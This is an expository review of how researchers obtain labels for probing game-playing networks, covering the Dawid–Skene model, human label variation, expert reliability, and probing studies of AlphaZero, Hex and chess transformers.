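In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. Their model treats the true answer as hidden and gives each labeller a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true answer. For good and bad moves, the matrix comes down to two numbers, the share of bad moves the player marks and the share of good moves the player marks by mistake. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the usual way to fit the model, which alternates between two estimates:

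1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority's verdicts.
2. Treat these as correct and count how often each player goes wrong, and in which direction.
3. Use these rates to work out the probability that each move is bad, giving more weight to the more reliable players.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The model improves on majority voting when players err in different ways, for instance when one marks too many moves and another too few. It needs at least three players. Two players can produce four patterns of marks on a move, which give three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns, which are two rates for each player and the overall share of bad moves. Three players can produce eight patterns, which give seven independent proportions, as many as the model's seven unknowns.

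We can apply the model to the marks that Ikeda and colleagues collected from A, B and C. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the three players share one rate of marking bad moves and another of marking good moves. The counts then imply that about 33 of the 244 moves were bad, and that each player marked 69% of the bad moves and 8% of the good ones.

| Players who marked the move | Moves | Estimated probability that it is bad |
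|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 99% |
| 2 | 18 | 81% |
| 1 | 48 | 13% |
| 0 | 167 | 1% |

By this estimate, each player is wrong about 11% of the time and the majority about 4.5% of the time. This result looks more believable than the one from A and B alone, but it depends on the model's central assumption that the labellers' answers are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024).

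This assumption fails if some bad moves are more obvious than others. Suppose that no player ever marked a good move. Suppose also that 20 moves were glaring mistakes, which each player marked 80% of the time, and another 126 were lesser mistakes, which each player marked 18% of the time. This reproduces all four counts in the table to within one move, but now 146 moves are bad instead of 33, and each player is wrong about 44% of the time, always by missing a bad move. The "bad" moves that the simpler model finds are then just the moves that players tend to mark. An extension called GLAD estimates a difficulty for each item as well as an ability for each labeller, but three labels per move are too few to settle which description is right.

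Shared mistakes also break the assumption. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assess a new test against an imperfect one. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* applied models of this kind to five tests for the gut bacterium campylobacter, using 623 patient samples. The usual reference test, a bacterial culture, misses some infections. A new test that detected them appeared to give false positives, so comparison with culture made every test look less accurate than it was. Three of the tests used the same method, and the best model allowed their errors to be related.

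*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out that three yes/no tests have only eight possible results, too few to estimate how the tests' errors are related along with the other unknowns. A larger panel of chess players would help if some had learned from different sources, but the researchers would have to know which players had. If every player follows the same mistaken rule, the model will count the rule's answers as correct. In the textbook example, it would estimate that each player errs about 4% of the time.

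### Disagreement as information

Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene model both assume that each position has one correct label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this is false for many questions about language. When people disagree about whether a picture contains a bird, someone has usually made a mistake, but people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic may all have good reasons. Plank calls the second kind of disagreement human label variation. Using a single label discards this variation, so Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels.

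A graded label is one way to keep this information. If two of three masters call a bishop bad, its label is 0.67, and the researcher scores a probe on how close its probability comes to that. The usual measure, cross-entropy, penalises confident answers that the labellers only partly support. For this bishop, a probe that answers 0.67 gets a penalty of 0.64, while one that answers 0.99 gets 1.54, although both would count as right if the label were set by majority vote.

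*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that the Dawid–Skene model, when applied to two collections of safety ratings, treated legitimate minority opinions as rater incompetence and shifted nearly all the probability to "unsafe".

Graded labels also limit how well a network can score, because an average over a few people only estimates what a large group would say. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) explains that even a perfect predictor of the large group's average can't have a correlation with the small group's average higher than the square root of the small group's reliability. In that study of how safe streets look to pedestrians, the ceiling was about 0.75 and the program reached 0.26. The three Go players' marks correlate at about 0.33, so the standard formula for the reliability of an average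 gives a ceiling of about 0.77. Raising the ceiling to 0.95 would take 19 players.

Plank acknowledges that researchers still have to separate errors from real variation, and which of the two a disagreement reflects depends on the question. Whether a position is won has one correct answer, so a graded label records only how hard the position is to judge. The rules of chess don't define a bad bishop, and players who follow Lund's book may reasonably disagree with those who follow the traditional definition, so a graded label suits that question better. Graded labels don't protect against shared mistakes, because three players who make the same mistake produce a label of 0 or 1, with no sign of doubt.

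### When experts deserve trust

Many experts can agree and still be wrong, so researchers need some other reason to trust them. Psychologists have looked for one in the conditions under which experts learn. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions largely because they had studied different occupations, with some finding poor judgment in clinical psychologists and others finding skill in physicists.

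Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein its successes, for instance among fire commanders. They expected to disagree but arrived at the same two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must offer reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them, with rapid and unequivocal feedback. They regard chess as meeting both conditions. Shanteau put chess masters, livestock judges and astronomers among the occupations with real expertise, and stockbrokers and court judges among those without it.

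Kahneman and Klein also warn that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that a person is skilled at some tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. A chess rating measures success in games, but labelling positions is a different task with different feedback.

Players get excellent feedback on tactical judgments, because overlooking a threat loses a piece on the next move. Feedback on positional judgments is slow and mixed, because the game may last another forty moves and both players will make unrelated mistakes. If a type of position is worth 55% instead of 50% to White, a player would need roughly 300 games from such positions to tell the advantage from luck, since a single result can be a win, a draw or a loss. Nobody plays that many games from most types of position, so players must rely heavily on teachers and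 books.

Feedback can also be missing. Go professionals who avoided the early 3-3 invasion never saw how it would have turned out. Kahneman and Klein describe a worse case, in which a physician who suspected that patients were about to develop typhoid felt their tongues to confirm it. The hunches kept coming true because the physician did not wash between patients and was infecting them.

Younger players can now enter a position into an engine and get an evaluation within seconds. This feedback is close to unequivocal when one side is clearly better. Go professionals' moves improved after 2016, as one would expect if better feedback produces better judgment, though the players also had new ideas to copy. The feedback is less useful for small advantages, because the engine forecasts games between engines.

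Players get almost no feedback of this kind on concept labels. A player who wrongly calls a bishop bad and then wins doesn't learn of the mistake from the result, and an engine evaluation doesn't include labels such as "bad bishop". Players learn the term from other players, who correct uses that differ from their own. This makes labels more consistent, but players also learn any mistake that their teachers share.

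Players' confidence cannot replace feedback. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is sparse or repetitive. A researcher who kept only the labels masters felt certain about might therefore end up with the most typical positions, where the textbook rules fit neatly, and would have no assurance that those rules were right.

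## Studies that look for expert concepts inside game-playing networks

A probe may fail to find a concept because the network lacks it, because the labels are bad, or because the probe is too weak to read what the network represents. How well researchers can tell these causes apart depends largely on where the labels came from. Some researchers have taken labels from computer code and others from strong players. In one study, grandmasters tried to learn concepts that came from the network instead of supplying labels.

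### Concepts written as code

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether its network represents human concepts. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A function for the bishop pair, for example, returns 1 if a player has a bishop on each colour and 0 if not. They took some functions from Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety, mobility and space, and wrote 116 more for features like forks, pins and pawn structure.

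The functions labelled positions from 100,000 games. McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 of these positions. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many stages of its training. Each probe was a weighted sum of 16,384 activations, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero.

Labels from code are perfectly reliable, and researchers can produce as many as they want. As a control, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes directly on the board input, because a network can't add information about a position and can only make it easier to read. A high probe score is therefore evidence about the network only if it is higher than the score of a probe trained on the input. As a second control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the probes weren't finding patterns in noise.

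Many concepts became easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and a second training run gave similar results. From the tenth layer onward, the probes accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish 8's total score.

The probes predicted one concept, the number of pawns on the bishop's colour, poorly at every layer. This does not show that AlphaZero lacks the concept of a bad bishop, because Guid's experts had found that a similar pawn penalty matched their own verdicts poorly. The result may also be due to the probe. Concepts involving pawns were predicted less well in general, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on weights may affect them most, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

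In twelve of the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's total score, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. White could capture Black's queen in all twelve. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search plays them out first, but AlphaZero's network has to allow for them. The study counted these differences as errors by the probe, even though Stockfish's scores were misleading about who stood better.

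McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of Stockfish 8 was arbitrary and that its evaluation is not equivalent to any grandmaster's. Its evaluation terms involve no search, so they don't change with search depth as engine scores do, but another engine would define them differently. The labels for these terms are correct by definition, so when a probe fails, the network may lack that quantity or the probe may be too weak. Either way, the failure doesn't show whether the network has the concept that players use.

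### Patterns that anyone can verify

In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Some patterns, such as the bridge, guarantee a connection. In a bridge, two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them, and filling either cell joins the pieces. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other. Anyone can check that a bridge works, so labeling one doesn't require an expert.

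Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed a version of AlphaZero for nine Hex concepts. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards by placing the pattern at some position and adding random enemy pieces. On the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's pieces. As a control, they trained probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged in a fixed way, which kept the information but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. They subtracted the accuracy on the rearranged boards from the accuracy on the real ones.

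The researchers also tested whether the network could use the concepts. For each pattern that helps the player who has it, they built 100 boards on which a player wins by completing the connection and loses otherwise. By the end of its training, AlphaZero could use all of these patterns to win.

Combining a probe with a behavioural test makes a failure easier to interpret. If the probe can't find the bridge but the program completes bridges whenever it has to, the probe is probably too weak. If both tests fail, the program probably lacks the concept. This works because a bridge has a provable consequence. A bad bishop doesn't force a particular result, so researchers can't build a position where recognising it guarantees a win.

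### Labels from strong players

Lomasov and colleagues studied a chess network with 270 million parameters that chooses moves without searching ahead. It plays standard chess at grandmaster level but is much weaker at Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, which makes memorised openings useless.

The standard positions came from the existing test suite, and the 240 that strong players annotated were all from Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues compared three kinds of probe:

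- A concept vector scores a position using as few activations as possible, and learns from pairs of positions with and without the concept.
- Logistic regression also gives each activation a weight, but it then uses a threshold to answer yes or no.
- A small neural network reads the activations for all 79 symbols that encode the position and move, instead of only the last.

The table shows the accuracy of the two better probes, in percent. Lomasov and colleagues trained them on standard positions and tested them on both kinds.

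| Concept | Concept vector, standard chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advance of the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
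| Pawn play in the centre | 85.68 | 74.59 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

Accuracy was lower on Chess960 for every concept and all three probes, by 7.6 points on average. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%, but only four of the 18 drops are larger than ten points, and the largest is 11.7.

The concept vectors may have outperformed logistic regression because their test was easier. A concept vector has no threshold, so its figure is probably the share of pairs it ranks correctly, where each pair has one position with the concept and one without. Suppose the scores of the two kinds of position follow bell curves of equal width. If the best threshold sorts 77% of positions correctly, ranking by the same scores will get about 85% of pairs right.

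The small neural network scored only 57% to 67% on standard chess, where guessing would score about 50%. It had access to all the activations that logistic regression used, so it failed to extract information that was present, probably because it had about twice as many weights to learn from few positions. A researcher who had tried only this probe might have concluded that the chess network barely represents these concepts.

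### Do lower scores on Chess960 show memorisation?

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the chess network relies on memorised patterns and has not learned the concepts themselves. But the labels for the standard and Chess960 positions also came from different people. They don't report how many players labelled the Chess960 positions, whether any two labelled the same position, or how often they agreed. They also don't report asking these players to label any standard positions, so the drop may partly reflect the change of labellers.

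A moderate difference in labelling could explain the whole drop. Suppose logistic regression recognises pawn play in the centre equally well in both games, but about one in seven Chess960 labels is wrong by the test suite's standard. By the formula for label errors, its score would fall from 81.8% to 72.6%, as in the table. The strong Go players who marked bad moves had an error rate of about one in eight, by the simplest estimate.

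The annotators chose positions that clearly illustrated each concept, which should have prevented many careless mistakes. But they and the test suite's compilers may still have disagreed about what counts as a clear example. Both collections probably contain few borderline cases, so a probe would likely score lower on ordinary positions.

Labels that mark a concept as absent are another weak point. A position filed under "open files" because it illustrates them best may well contain a knight outpost too, and it is then mislabeled if used as an example without one. Written comments on games, which Tomlin, He and Klein used to study Go networks, have the same problem, because a commentator who doesn't mention a feature may have found something else more interesting.

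The samples are also small. With 40 Chess960 positions that have the concept and 40 that don't, a score of 73% could plausibly be ten points too high or too low. The drop for any single concept is therefore uncertain, though all six would be unlikely to go in the same direction by chance.

The probe might also have learned features that accompany the concept only in standard chess, such as a king castled in the usual place, and could then miss a concept that the network does represent in Chess960. Training the probe on Chess960 positions should solve this problem. When Lomasov and colleagues did so, concept vectors scored slightly higher on three concepts and lower on the other three, while logistic regression scored lower on all six. But with 40 positions per concept and 1,024 activations, both probes may have had too little training data.

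Functions like McGrath and colleagues' would allow a cleaner test, because the same code could label hundreds of thousands of positions from each game, keeping the labeller and the sample size the same. If the scores still dropped, the cause would have to be in the network or the probe.

Some evidence from a similar network suggests that playing strength depends partly on familiar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to imitate Stockfish's moves. On Lichess, it reached about the same rating in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it did worse in Chess960, finishing above only one of them, compared with three in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised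 openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games. However, the network kept some of its skill in unfamiliar positions and made legal moves more than 99% of the time.

The test suite's labels probably don't explain why the probes scored no higher than 86% on standard chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for themes from the same suite in AlphaZero and found that 92% of the conditions defining their concept vectors held. Their measure may not match Lomasov and colleagues' exactly, but the result suggests that these labels allow a higher score.

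### Why scores fall in later layers

Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They take this to mean that the network's representations become less human as they become more useful for choosing moves.

Label errors can't cause this pattern, because the probes had the same labels at every layer. Errors only make differences between layers look smaller. If 12% of labels are wrong at random, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to about 15. Players' labels are therefore much safer for comparing layers than for comparing two collections that different people labelled.

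The pattern still doesn't show that the concepts disappear. McGrath and colleagues found similar drops in AlphaZero for some concepts, including threats. They suggest that the network may use the information in a calculation and then discard it, or encode it in a way a linear probe can't read.

The high scores in early layers are also open to question. Early layers are close to the raw board input, where it is easy to see how far the pawns have advanced. Without a control that measures how well the concept can be read from the input alone, we can't tell how much of the score is due to the network's computation.

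### Grandmasters as learners

Schut and colleagues reversed the usual procedure. They took concepts from AlphaZero and tested whether grandmasters could learn them. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes how they found the concepts:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.
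2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search. They then looked for a direction in the activations along which the chosen line scored higher at every step.
3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. As a control, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage, which also required the earlier version to know little of the concept beforehand, removed 97.6% of the candidates.
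4. They removed another 27.1% because the directions did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

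| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of eleven puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, so it is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

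In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour drew a black pawn forward, which weakened Black's king and let White later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

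The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a plan as "not natural". They found the positions very complicated and, even after seeing a solution, said the idea was hard to spot. These comments show that they appreciated the moves, but the evidence that they learned from them comes from their scores.

A grandmaster in this study could learn a concept tacitly and show it by choosing better moves. The experts never saw a name for the concept, and they weren't asked to supply one or say where the concept was present. The design still relies on a ground truth, because it treats AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. In a position with two equally good moves, a grandmaster who chose the one AlphaZero didn't would get no credit.

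The gain may also have a more general cause than the concepts, since a player who has seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might look harder for surprising moves in any position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, although the researchers used that control when they trained the earlier version of the program. If such a group had improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the gain.

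If a grandmaster doesn't improve, the concept may be too hard to learn from four examples, or the grandmaster may already know it. The direction in the activations also may not correspond to any single idea, or the later puzzles may be harder. Each grandmaster worked on different concepts, so the study can't show whether two of them would have learned the same thing from the same examples.

### Naming what a network has learned

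When researchers find a pattern in a network without using labels, someone still has to describe it. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions. They describe one concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres across the whole board, but say that any label risks oversimplifying it. They also calculated how the concept from the bishop puzzle relates to familiar ones, and found links to space and to recapturing material. Even so, they say it may not be clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

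Researchers also describe what individual parts of a network do. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports that one attention head, a component that combines information from different squares, suppresses "aimless" knight moves in a version of the network Maia. Whether a knight move is aimless is itself a positional judgment, so another strong player might describe the same moves differently. Researchers could test the description by asking several players to use it to predict which moves the head will suppress. The description would be wrong if the players agreed with one another but predicted incorrectly, and too vague to test if they disagreed.

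*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) explains engine evaluations rather than network activations. The method removes pieces in many combinations, measures how Stockfish's estimate of White's chances changes, and gives each piece a share of the evaluation. In one position, a black rook hemmed in by pawns gets a share of 0.32 and a free white rook gets 0.56. In another, a good knight gets a larger share than a bad bishop. Spinnato selected the positions and judged whether the numbers matched the textbook themes, so the examples show that a match is possible but not how often it occurs. A low share also doesn't show why a piece is worth little. Testing whether the pawns explain the black rook's low share would require moving them and repeating the calculation.

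An explanation written as code is easier to test. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) scores explanations by how well they generalise from eight example positions. It compares its method, BinProp, with a system by Kim and colleagues that applies 21 concept probes to the chess network Leela Chess Zero and bases its commentary on the five highest-ranked concepts. The language model Fable 5 translated this commentary into yes/no functions so that both methods could be scored the same way. The commentary system scored 0.051, compared with 0.031 for a simple baseline and 0.296 for BinProp.

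The commentary system may have scored low because its probes picked the wrong concepts, because the 21 concepts are too general, or because the translation lost part of the meaning. Two automatic checks guarded against translation errors, but commentary that failed them scored zero, which could lower the average. One example suggests that the concepts are too general. To explain a knight move from a 1980 game by Anatoly Karpov, the system cited the knight's position in the centre. This was correct, but knights stand in the centre in many positions where the same move would make no sense. BinProp's explanation combined material, king safety and attacking pressure, and generalised much better.
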